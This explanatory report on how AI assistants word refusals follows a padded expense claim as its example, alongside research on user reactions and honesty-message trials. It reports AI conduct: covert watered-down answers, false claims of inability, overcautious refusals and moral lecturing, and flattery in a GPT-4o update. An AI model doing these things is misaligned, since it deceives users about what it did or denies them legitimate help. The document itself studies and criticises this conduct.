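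Hidden refusals also harm honest people most. Suppose the employee asks for £60 because she forgot to mention a second bill for £22. If the assistant quietly enters £38, she may submit the form without noticing and lose money she is owed. If it tells her what it has done, she can correct it in a few seconds. Similarly, the genealogist who gets a vague answer may conclude that there isn't much to know about tracing a family.

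### What developers aim for

Most current models refuse openly. In tests by Li and colleagues, 90% of refusals explicitly stated that the model would not do what the person asked. Only 4% of all replies provided part of the requested content. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that the nine models they tested rarely used the study's vague style.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to reward models, which score replies during training. The six they tested often ranked vague partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, which the researchers consider a fault because users prefer the style. But the style earns its ratings through concealment, so a low score may be the better outcome. It's unclear whether the reward models' scores reflected the concealment or just the lack of detail.

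OpenAI has moved towards partial answers too. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes a training method that penalises unsafe content according to its severity and rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can. GPT-5, which uses the method, gave fewer flat refusals than the older o3 and more often offered safe alternatives or partial answers without usable details. Human evaluators consistently favoured the new approach.

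A safe completion in this sense need not be deceptive, because the assistant can answer in general terms and say that it is leaving out the details. But a reward for safety and helpfulness doesn't by itself encourage the assistant to say so, and the ratings collected by Zheng and colleagues suggest that evaluators might not mind if it doesn't. The model would have to learn this candour from the written policies that are also part of its training. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

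In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A deliberately incomplete answer that seems complete is hard to reconcile with being truthful about what the model does. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, which leaves more of the wording to the model's judgement.

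Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that Claude should be open about declining, though it need not always explain why, and should not give a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. The best-rated refusal in the experiment would be dishonest by that standard.

### Giving a reason

People find an open refusal more acceptable when it includes a reason. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, refusals with an explanation scored about 1.5 points higher than direct refusals for transparency, 0.9 higher for ethical appropriateness and 0.8 higher for satisfaction. So an explanation improves people's understanding of a refusal more than their satisfaction with it, as one would expect if they mostly mind not getting what they asked for. Wester and colleagues also found that people disliked denials without a reason, whether the model lacked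 an ability or a policy prevented it from complying.

The evidence is less clear on which kind of reason people prefer. Capability refusals did better than ethics-based refusals in the Arena, but the two kinds answered different requests. Wester and colleagues examined technical limits and policy restrictions in separate studies, and Zheng and colleagues let GPT-4o choose whatever reason suited the question. A fair test would keep the request the same and vary only the reason for refusing it.

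Honesty rules out some wordings anyway. If the assistant is able to type £60, it shouldn't say that it can't. That excuse may spare the employee's feelings, but it may also lead her to waste time rephrasing the request. If she later sees the assistant edit the same field for someone else, she will have good reason to doubt its other statements.

An assistant can fairly cite a rule as its reason for refusing if the rule exists. "The company only reimburses what you paid" is true and attributes the limit to the company, so the employee doesn't have to defend herself. People may also accept this reason more easily from a chatbot, because they expect chatbots to follow rules. An employer's expense rule is more informative than an AI provider's policy, which the models that Li and colleagues tested rarely cited. If the assistant says "My guidelines don't allow this," the employee doesn't learn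 what is wrong with the claim or how to fix it.

Sometimes the assistant's real reason for refusing is ethical, and citing a vague rule would be evasive. If someone asks for help threatening a former partner, a reply that mentions only the terms of service leaves out the ethical objection. For the expense claim, the assistant can usually refuse without citing a general principle or a policy, because the employee already gave the best reason when she wrote that the dinner cost £38.

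### Judging the request

A refusal can object to a request without condemning the person who made it. "A £60 claim would be false" criticizes only the claim, while "I'm not comfortable helping you deceive your employer" implies that the person meant to deceive someone. Both would probably count as ethics-based refusals under Li and colleagues' scheme, so the 70% share of such refusals in their tests doesn't show how often refusals contain an accusation.

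The models' refusals explicitly described the request or its purpose as wrong least often when the request was about suicide or self-harm, but even then about 40% did so. The models rarely softened their refusals the way people do with each other. None of the models hedged, and only about 3% of refusals gave some explanation before saying no.

In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) examined how chatbots' refusals regulate moral values. She found that many begin apologetically and then make the matter sound more serious. An assistant that apologises to the employee and then explains the importance of integrity would fit this pattern, and the apology would not make the explanation less of a reproach.

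A kindly worded refusal can also sound judgemental. When someone asked for instructions on paralysing a person with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and recommended a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues classify this as empathy, but say that it may feel like an accusation of being ill and provoke the user to argue. Their concern is reasonable, but such a referral may still be worthwhile. In another of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 refers someone looking for sexual images of children to the Stop It Now helpline, and the reThink project showed that a few people do contact that service after seeing a message about it. The possible benefit is large enough to justify offending some people. An expense assistant that asked about money troubles in response to a padded claim would risk offending people without a comparable benefit.

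Li and colleagues and Zappavigna analysed only the wording, so neither study shows that moral judgements in refusals do harm. The Arena votes are only weak evidence that people mind being judged, and there is little sign that honesty messages provoke reactance on average. Softer wording may have drawbacks too, since *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) describes a trade-off between reactance and engagement in chatbots' feedback.

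The better argument for leaving out the lecture on honesty is that it gives the employee no new information. Once she reads that a £60 claim would be false, she knows what is wrong with it. If she doesn't know that the company treats padding as fraud, a sentence saying so is useful to her, and amounts to a warning.

Anthropic's constitution lists lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice among the faults of an overcautious assistant. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against paternalism. A model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the person's own decision. An assistant can still refuse under this guidance, because it is deciding only what it will write itself, but it has little room to tell the user what kind of person to be.

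### Apologising

Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely apologise when they refuse, though their predecessors nearly always did. Li and colleagues worry that nothing equally considerate has replaced the apologies. OpenAI's newer models are judgemental about requests more often than GPT-4o was, while Anthropic's were already judgemental in early 2024.

It isn't clear that users are worse off without the old apologies, which were largely a formula. GPT-4o usually said "I'm sorry" without giving a reason for the refusal. Customers in the studies by Yu and colleagues also found a chatbot's emotional apologies insincere. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary apologies systematically, so we can't use their ratings to judge the effect of apologizing.

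An apology also suggests that the speaker has done something wrong. If the assistant apologises for not writing a false claim, the employee could conclude that a better assistant would have written it. An apology is more fitting when the refusal is due to a fault in the product, such as a failure to open an attachment. The assistant can express sympathy about the lost receipt without apologising for the refusal.

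### Offering something else

Findings on refusals that offer an alternative seem to conflict. People generally liked the diverting style in experiments by Wester and colleagues, but Zheng and colleagues found that redirection did no better than an explanation, and did worse on transparency and appropriateness.

The difference may lie in how much help people got. In the sample redirection that Zheng and colleagues give, the assistant offers to suggest general resources on a safer topic. The person then has to send another message and may still get nothing useful. Li and colleagues also distinguish between offering help and giving it. Models offered to help with something else or changed the subject in 55% of refusals, and provided substantive alternative help in 39%. The second figure is rough, because the model that did the counting agreed with human coders on only 83% of a test sample. It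 also includes substantive alternatives whether or not they were useful to the person.

Offering an alternative can also be an imposition, because in politeness theory a suggestion puts pressure on the other person to do something they didn't ask to do. It is worse if the suggestion contains a hidden reproach, such as "A better approach would be to report your expenses accurately." An alternative is more welcome if it serves the aim behind the request. The employee presumably wants her money back, and a finished £38 claim with a note about the receipt is most of what she needs.

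For some requests, the assistant has no suitable alternative to offer. Li and colleagues found that models provided alternatives least often when the request concerned sexual or violent crimes. When someone asks how to injure a person, a short refusal is enough, and the assistant doesn't need to suggest a related topic.

### One refusal, rewritten

Suppose the employee has written that the dinner cost £38, that she has lost the receipt, and that she wants a claim for £60. The assistant replies:

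"I can't help with that."

The first change is to state truthfully what the assistant is refusing:

"I won't write the claim for £60."

This replaces a false claim of inability and makes clear that only the figure is the problem. No rating study supports this change on its own. Zheng and colleagues' results even suggest that she would be happier with a vague draft that left the amount blank. The reason for the change is that, before she signs the form, she should know what the assistant has and hasn't done.

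Next comes the reason:

"I won't write the claim for £60, because you told me the dinner cost £38."

This change has the best support, since people in both sets of experiments preferred refusals with a reason to refusals without one. Which reason to give is a judgement call. This one is specific and true, and she can check it by scrolling up. It also doesn't accuse her of anything, because people do mistype figures.

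Many current models would add that inflating expenses is dishonest. The rewritten reply leaves out that statement and any apology. The evidence for leaving out either one is weak, but neither would tell her anything she needs to know.

The assistant then does the part of the job that it can do honestly:

"I won't write the claim for £60, because you told me the dinner cost £38. Here is a claim for £38, with a note to finance that you lost the receipt."

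The results for the diverting style and the evaluations of safe completions support this. Writing the claim straight away is probably better than offering to write it, though no experiment has compared the two directly. The reply is also a kind of partial compliance, but an open one, because the assistant tells her in the first sentence what is missing.

Finally, the assistant allows for the possibility that it has misunderstood:

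"If there was a second bill, tell me the amount and I'll add it."

People who imagined a harmless motive gave open refusals their lowest ratings, so a mistaken refusal is likely to annoy people most. This sentence lets an honest employee quickly correct the mistake. A dishonest employee could invent a bill, but she would have to state a specific falsehood, and fewer people seem willing to do that than to ask for a vague favour.

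## What people do after a refusal

After the assistant declines to write the £60 claim, the employee still has to decide what to do about her dinner expense. The table lists her options.

| What she does next | What the chat log shows | What she claims |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the claim | Nothing more | £0 |
| Accepts the £38 claim | Her agreement, or nothing more | £38 |
| Asks again in other words | Another request | Depends on the reply |
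| Goes to another assistant or a colleague | Nothing more | Probably £60 |
| Fills in the form herself | Nothing more | Probably £60 |

The refusal has changed her conduct only if she would otherwise have filed the false claim and now drops it or accepts the £38 version. Dropping the claim isn't a good result, though, because she loses £38 that the company owes her. Asking again isn't always a sign of dishonesty, since she may be explaining that there was a second bill.

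The assistant's provider usually has only the chat log, which can look the same in four of the five cases.

### Rephrasing and leaving in chat logs

The largest log study, by Kireyev, compared refused requests with nearly identical ones that the same model had answered. The main results cover 13 samples of chats from 2023 to 2025, each with a single model, and include only requests that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. In seven samples, a refusal made people less likely to send a second message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

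The table covers the seven samples with a clear effect. The two middle columns are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Wrote again after a refusal | Would have written again after an answer (estimate) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 16.5% | 33.9% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 14.1% | 27.5% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
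| Vicuna-33b | 17.7% | 29.6% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 21.3% | 31.1% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 10.5% | 18.1% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | 22.5% | 29.6% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, riskier traffic | 7.1% | 10.0% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |

Most people don't write again even when they get an answer. With the November 2023 model, about 86 in 100 people stopped after a refusal, but about 72 of them would have stopped anyway. Unlike many people who stop after an answer, those who stop after a refusal haven't got what they wanted, at least not from that chat. So the refusal may matter a lot to them even if it has only a small effect on whether people write again.

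We can learn little from some of the unclear results, for a similar reason. In the sample of riskier requests to GPT-4.1 mini, fewer than 2% of people wrote again, whether or not the model had refused, so there was little room for a refusal to lower that rate.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, people seemed more likely to write again after a refusal, at about 32% compared with an estimated 24% without one. But the interval for the difference runs from 6 points lower to 22 points higher. Much of the apparent increase came from persistent individuals, and the increase shrank to 2 points when Kireyev compared only requests from different users.

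Across all 13 samples, the models refused the opening request in 22,242 chats, and people wrote again in 3,046 of them, or 14%. Some of those messages were blank. A language model sorted the 2,651 that contained text:

- 58% repeated or rephrased the request.
- 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying.
- 10% moved to a new topic.
- 8% complained without asking again.
- The rest were mostly thanks or small talk.

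After an answer, only 7% of follow-ups tried to pressure or trick the model, and 1% complained. Most (83%) repeated or refined the request, an even higher share than after a refusal, because people normally continue a chat that way.

Of all refused chats, about 9% contain a visible second attempt at the same request and about 1% a change of subject. In 86%, the person sent nothing more. The log doesn't show how many of these people gave up, so it wouldn't support a provider's claim that its refusals had deterred 86% of people.

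Some people who appeared to leave after a refusal were still on the site. People often sent much the same request in more than one chat, and because each chat counted separately, someone who asked again in a new chat appears in the log as having left the old one. In about four-fifths of the matched pairs in Kireyev's three largest samples, both requests came from the same internet address.

The logs also come from free research sites, which attract enthusiasts and people testing the models. An employee with a deadline may keep trying longer after a refusal than someone trying out a chatbot, or she may give up sooner and do the job herself.

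Rephrasing is common after other disappointing replies too. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, collected 58 chats between GPT-3.5 and people who didn't work or study in computing. They rephrased a request in 14 of the chats (24%), compared with 3 of 58 (5%) in a sample from Chatbot Arena. Most of the published examples are ordinary corrections, such as asking for a shorter email. In one chat, a user asked for restaurants within a mile and got the reply that the model couldn't list them because it had no real-time data. The user asked what real-time data meant, why the model couldn't send historical data instead, and what it knew most about, and then left without a list. Counting every follow-up to a refusal as an attempt to get round it would misclassify these questions.

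Other people respond by asking for less. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot project, collected people's chats and their accounts of how the chats had gone. One participant got frustrated and "just resorted to simple tasks" that ChatGPT could manage. If refusals have the same effect, an employee whose honest £38 claim the assistant mistakenly refused might stop using it for expenses altogether, and the log would not show the reason.

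### Going to another assistant

A refusal matters less if another assistant will fulfill the request. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how refusals affect which model people prefer and whether people make risky requests at all.

They used a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics for choices between a few distinct options, such as travelling by bus or by car. The model assumes that each option has some value to a person, and that the person usually but not always picks the one with the higher value. Researchers can't observe the values, so they look for the ones that best explain the choices people made. In the simplest version, if assistants A and B have values *V*(A) and *V*(B), the chance that someone picks A is

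*P*(A) = *e*^*V*(A) / (*e*^*V*(A) + *e*^*V*(B))

Suppose assistant A gives better answers than assistant B, so that people value A at 2 and B at 1. Neither refuses safe requests, and A gets 73% of the choices for those. Now suppose each refusal lowers an assistant's value by 3, and A refuses 60% of risky requests while B refuses 10%. A's value for risky requests is then 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2 and B's is 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, so A's share of those falls to 38%. If a fifth of all requests are risky, A's overall share is 66%. If a law then made B refuse 60% of risky requests too, A would lead by 1 on every request, and its overall share would rise to 73%.

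These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kireyev and Vitorino report. They found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source models and had larger market shares, but also refused more often. Open-source models competed for people with risky requests. Requiring every provider to follow the same moderation rules could therefore give the proprietary models a larger share of the market.

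A regulator who wanted to stop people from moving to a more lenient assistant would probably want such a rule. No other assistant would then help the employee with her £60 claim, but she might also have fewer assistants to choose from. Kireyev and Vitorino treat this as a trade-off and work out which moderation policies lead to the least market concentration for a given level of safety.

Whether people make a risky request at all matters more for preventing harm. If refusals make risky requests less rewarding, some people may ask for something safe instead. The 1% of logged chats in which people changed the subject might be examples of this, but people who expect a refusal may never type the request, and their decision would not appear in the logs.

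However, votes on LMArena measure switching only indirectly. The site picks two models at random and hides their names until the person has voted, so nobody in the data leaves one assistant for another. The market shares are predictions based on which replies people preferred. Pasch also found that Arena voters rarely choose a refusal, but an employee may stay with an assistant that refuses her because her company pays for it, or because it already has her receipts.

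At least one user has apparently gone elsewhere after a refusal. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user refine a plan for an online smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A few weeks later the user came back to update a report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI's researchers traced hashtags from the report to posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. OpenAI thinks the operators probably used Chinese models running on their own computers.

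OpenAI could follow this case only because the user returned to ChatGPT with the paperwork. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that such operations don't always rely on a single model, but OpenAI can't count the users who don't return after a refusal. The case is also a poor guide to how easily other users switch models, because a government campaign has staff and other tools. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more effective, so the refusal may have done some good even though it didn't stop the plan.

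### Refusals during mental health support

Giving up after a refusal is a good outcome when someone wanted help with a false claim, but it may leave a person in distress with no help at all. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

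They divide the experience of a refusal into five phases, beginning before the refusal itself:

- **Expectations:** People decide what the chatbot is for. One user had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly from newspaper articles, and was angry when it wouldn't discuss something.
- **The trigger:** The chatbot judges a message to be risky, sometimes wrongly. A man who remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older was told to see a doctor.
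- **The wording:** Some users felt shamed by a blunt refusal. One nevertheless preferred it to a gentle change of subject, because she could at least tell what was happening.
- **The referral:** Many refusals end by recommending professional help or a crisis line. Users who couldn't afford care, or who feared that a crisis line would send the police, found this useless or worse.
- **The aftermath:** People come to accept the refusal, look for help elsewhere, or do without.

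The interviews include an example of each outcome in the last phase. The user who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided it had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another came to see the refusal as a machine's attempt to be safe, but still felt nobody could help him. A third switched to Gemini, which she found less thorough but willing to give some guidance.

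The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, though they saw a risk in it. One said that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another pointed out that therapists also upset clients when they have to report a suicide risk, but can try to repair the relationship afterwards. Participants suggested that a chatbot could later ask whether the person had contacted anyone.

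In the survey, people rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07, close to the neutral midpoint of 4, while users gave a slightly negative 3.64. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups also rated different examples, since users saw ones that matched their own chatbot use and professionals saw a random selection. Most of the examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to post about bad experiences than good ones.

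Both groups together rated the long-term effects higher than the short-term ones (4.07 compared with 3.49). This fits the account of the man who eventually accepted the advice, but the ratings were guesses, and nobody followed the users in the examples to see what happened.

Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, so the study can't show how common any of these reactions is, and Tang and colleagues don't claim that it can. The interviews do show that someone's first reaction may not last, and that what people do next depends partly on the help available where they live.

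If people sometimes change their minds later, it matters whether the chatbot mentions outside help more than once. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how long 17 chatbots kept recommending help in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each recommendation until the chatbot stopped making them. Persistence varied widely. Claude, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models were among those that stopped soonest, and companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent. The test had no real users, so it can't show how much persistence helps. A man interviewed by Tang and colleagues felt "infantilized" after a single suggestion to see a doctor, and a second might well have driven him away.

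### Whether refusals prevent harm or move it

To show that refusals prevent harm, researchers would have to compare what people eventually did after a refusal, by any means, with what similar people did after the assistant helped them. Suppose 100 employees ask an assistant to write a false £60 claim, it refuses, and 35 of them file one anyway, by hand or with another assistant's help. If 95 out of 100 similar employees file one when the assistant writes it for them, the refusals prevented 60 false claims.

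Such a comparison is hard to arrange for dangerous requests, because researchers would have to help a randomly chosen group of people do something harmful. Kireyev avoids this problem by using existing chats in which the model refused some requests and answered similar ones. But the logs end with the chat, so they don't show what people did afterward. The method also works badly for the strictest models. Llama 2, for example, refused 68% of the risky requests in its sample, and its refusals were so predictable that there were too few similar requests it had answered.

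Researchers could also check whether people take refused requests to other providers. If one company tightened its rules on a certain kind of request and the others didn't, the others might see more of those requests in the following weeks. Measuring this would require logs from several competing companies, and those logs would still leave out requests to models that people run on their own computers.

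No published study appears to have tracked what people eventually did after an assistant refused their request and compared them with a control group. The evaluation of warnings on Pornhub had the same gap. An employer is better placed than most to run such a study, because it can hold both the chat logs and the claims that employees later file.

A refusal may prevent some of the harm from small lies, even when people carry on alone. In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who typed in their own die rolls were more honest than those who wrote rules for a program. Some employees who would let an assistant write £60 may therefore hesitate to type it themselves. This is only a guess, because the experiments assigned people to a method at random, but an employee who has asked for a false claim has already shown that she is willing to make one. Participants who could choose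 their agent also tended to prefer a dishonest one, so some employees who hesitate may look for a more willing assistant.

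## Testing a message before it is used

A company can most reliably find out whether a message makes its employees more honest by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who sees the message. If the groups are large, they will be similar in everything else, so a clear difference in their claims is probably due to the message.

### Setting up the trial

The company first has to decide which behaviour it wants to change. The goal has to be something it can count, such as "reduce the number of meal claims above the amount on the card record", because "make people more honest" is too vague to test.

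One group in the test should see no message, because people's behaviour can change over time without one. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through repeated sessions with a chatbot. In every group, including those without the features under test, people came to see the chatbot as more competent and to feel closer to it. With only one group, researchers could have attributed that change to the feature they were testing.

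People in another arm should see the same message from a person, such as a named colleague in finance who has agreed to send it. Comparing the arms shows whether people respond to the words or to who sends them. The wording has to be identical, because in some studies comparing human and AI advice, the content differed as well as the source. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* used a clean version of this design. People did a paid die-roll task knowing that either a person or a machine would verify their reports, and the researchers separately varied how transparent the verification was.

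The main outcome should be something people do. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbots and measured how often people went along with the decision the chatbot was steering them towards. Of its five groups, one got no warning, two were briefed before the conversation and two were warned during it. An overall statistical test showed that the groups differed, but such a test doesn't identify which warning helped. A company comparing several groups should therefore specify its most important comparison before the test begins.

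A second, later measurement can catch moral licensing and effects that take time to appear. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people cut back on AI for two weeks. Two weeks after that period ended, they were still less lonely, and the researchers found changes in their psychological needs that hadn't appeared when the period ended.

Before collecting any data, the company should write down the outcomes it will measure, the sample size and the analysis, and preferably publish them (preregistration). Otherwise it can try several outcomes and report whichever looks best. The plan should also state what would count as evidence that the message doesn't work. In their trial of labels about flattering chatbots, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues decided in advance to accept "no meaningful effect" only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement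 of 0.15 standard deviations or more. They tested two labels about flattery on two outcomes, and only one of the four results met this rule. The other three were inconclusive, which readers can easily miss when a paper reports no significant effect.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the trial uses the die-roll task, and that individual reports have a standard deviation of 1.5, about what the confidence intervals in the advice experiment by Leib and colleagues imply. With *n* people in each arm, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/*n*). A test at the usual 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For a real difference *d* to pass that mark in 80% of trials (80% power), it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *n* gives

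*n* per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / *d*²

The last column of the table compares *d* with the amount of cheating in that experiment among people who read no advice. Their reports averaged 3.99, whereas honest reports would average about 3.5.

| Difference in average report (*d*) | People needed per arm | Share of the cheating removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98 | More than there was |
| 0.42 | 200 | 86% |
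| 0.2 | 882 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 3,528 | 20% |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A trial with 98 people per arm can reliably detect only effects at least as large as that of the advice to lie. With 200 per arm, a trial can reliably detect a message's effect only if the message removes nearly all the cheating.

The number of participants needed also depends on the standard deviation of the reports. In a completely honest group it is 1.71, so a trial among mostly honest people needs up to 30% more participants. Having each person report ten rolls instead of one would reduce the noise from the dice, and the tax game has no such noise.

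### How large an effect to expect

The sample size depends on a guess about how large the message's effect will be, and published research tends to make that guess too high. Honesty prompts and warnings are nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing the financial incentives much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, but it also found moderate publication bias.

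Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged publication bias in nudging research to be severe. Correcting for it lowered the average effect to 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The average fell from 0.25 to 0.00 for nudges that provide information, the category closest to warnings, and from 0.22 to 0.01 for "assistance", which covers reminders and commitments.

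Some nudges may work even when the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrected models still leave wide variation between nudges, and that they assume researchers left many harmful nudges unpublished. It calculates that the nudges that do work have an average effect of 0.26 under the model used by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues. But an average of only the positive effects is always positive, and it would be about 0.24 even if effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with the spread that the model estimates. The 0.26 figure is a reason to think that some messages work, but it doesn't help a company tell whether its own message is one of them.

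There is no reliable way to pick effective messages in advance. *How Effective Are Digital Green Nudges?* (Beermann, Enkmann and colleagues, 2024) also found a corrected average effect indistinguishable from zero and large differences between studies. Neither the type of nudge nor personalisation significantly explained those differences.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) is the best guide to effects outside the laboratory. It covers all trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such messages for government agencies, including those that failed. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people doing what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and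 most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

The working paper DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reports that the median arm had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The people the researchers asked to predict the average effect in the nudge units gave a median answer of 4 points, though those who worked on nudges for a living came closer, at just under 2.

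Some of the academic average comes from studies that should be excluded. Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) reports that the three largest effects came from one experiment in a Swedish supermarket. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands appeared to triple the organic bananas' share of banana sales, from 25% to 76%. But the researchers had compared these sales with the previous week's instead of using a random control group. Without that paper, the academic average falls from 8.7 to 6.4 points, still far above 1.4.

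A company that plans its trial around the effect of 0.43 from Mertens and colleagues would recruit 85 people per arm. If its message's true effect is only 0.09, the average for honesty oaths, the trial has about a 9% chance of a significant result. Detecting an effect that small reliably takes 1,936 people per arm. To be significant in the smaller trial, the measured effect would have to be at least 0.30, more than three times the true one. If journals publish only the trials with significant results, companies that rely on them will also plan trials that are too small.

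### How a test can mislead

A large random trial can still give the wrong answer if it measures the wrong thing, such as user satisfaction. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. Ratings that improve while the claims stay the same would be the warning sign for an honesty message, and a company can see this only if it records both.

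Tests that use imagined situations also may not show how people would behave in real ones. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), participants imagined chatting with an AI representative, which in one version made small talk about the flu season. The researchers preregistered their studies, but preregistration can't solve this problem. One sign that answers may not match real behavior is that they hardly change when researchers vary the motive or the stakes, as happened with the imagined blackmailers and genealogists.

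Testing one reply at a time misses effects that build up over repeated use. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Yet when 500 other people tried three styles of chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that asked people which version they preferred after one conversation would have chosen the one with the worse result after three weeks.

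Simulated users allow longer tests, but their behaviour can be too regular. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the scripted user turned down help in the same words every time, whereas real people may soften their refusal, explain it or change their minds.

A new message may also work only because it is new. A company can check this by comparing the gap between the test and control groups in the first and last weeks, as *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) did for an AI method of encouraging people to exercise. The group using the method was still ahead of the control group in the fourth week, and its lead had not clearly grown or shrunk. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, cite research in which the effect of home energy reports faded by only 10 to 20% a year even after the reports stopped. But responses to the Twitter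 prompts declined faster, which suggests that a company shouldn't count on an effect lasting.

A message that has no effect on honesty can appear to work if some people stop using the assistant after seeing it. Suppose there are 100 employees in each arm and 20 in each would pad their claims. The message persuades nobody to stop padding, but ten of the padders who see it switch to a paper form. The assistant's log then shows 10 padded claims among 90 employees, or 11%, compared with 20% in the other arm. A sign of this problem is that more people are missing from one arm than from the other. Teng and colleagues lost six of their 53 participants before the two-week follow-up, and found no significant differences in age, gender or initial ratings between those six and the rest. The check was useful, but with six people it could have detected only a very large difference. A better solution is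 to use an outcome that can be measured even for people who leave, such as the company's payment records.

Results may come from a model that nobody uses any more. The trial of labels that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues published in 2026 used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the advice experiment used GPT-J. An outdated model matters less when testing a fixed sentence above a form than when testing a conversation, because the sentence stays the same when the model changes. A company should record the exact version, keep it unchanged during the trial, and repeat at least a small test after a major update.

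### A trial plan for one message

The plan below tests the specific honesty prompt from the section on wording, which nobody has tested without a promise attached. It suits a supplier of expense software with many client companies, because few single employers have enough staff to test the prompt on. It covers meals that employees paid for with a company card in their own name, so the finance department can see what each meal cost.

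| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Message | "Enter the amount you paid for the meal. If you add anything to it, even to round it up, the claim is false." |
| Behaviour to change | Claiming more for a meal than it cost |
| Participants | 13,500 employees, assigned at random the first time they start a meal claim without a receipt |
| Arms | No message; the message from the assistant; the same message from a named colleague in finance |
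| Duration | Eight weeks with the message on every such claim, then eight weeks without it |
| Main outcome | Whether the employee's first claim is correct, padded or lost after 30 days |
| Delayed outcome | Padding on all expenses, including taxis, in the second eight weeks |
| Check for wear-off | The gap between the arms in weeks 1–2 compared with weeks 7–8 |
| Main analysis | Assistant's message against no message, with everyone counted in their original arm |

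A claim counts as padded if it exceeds the card record by more than £1 and the employee has no second bill to explain the difference. It counts as lost if she drops it or claims less than she paid. The staff who classify the claims shouldn't know who saw the message. Ratings of the message can also be measured, but they don't affect the decision whether to use it.

The company has to decide in advance how to weigh padded claims against lost ones. Padding the dinner claim costs the employer £22, while dropping it costs the employee £38, about 1.7 times as much. Rounding up, because the person who loses out has done nothing wrong, the plan counts a lost claim as twice as bad as a padded one:

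harm score = padded claims + 2 × lost claims

The company adopts the message if the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in this score is entirely above zero. These invented results, per 100 employees, show how the rule works.

| | Padded | Lost | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
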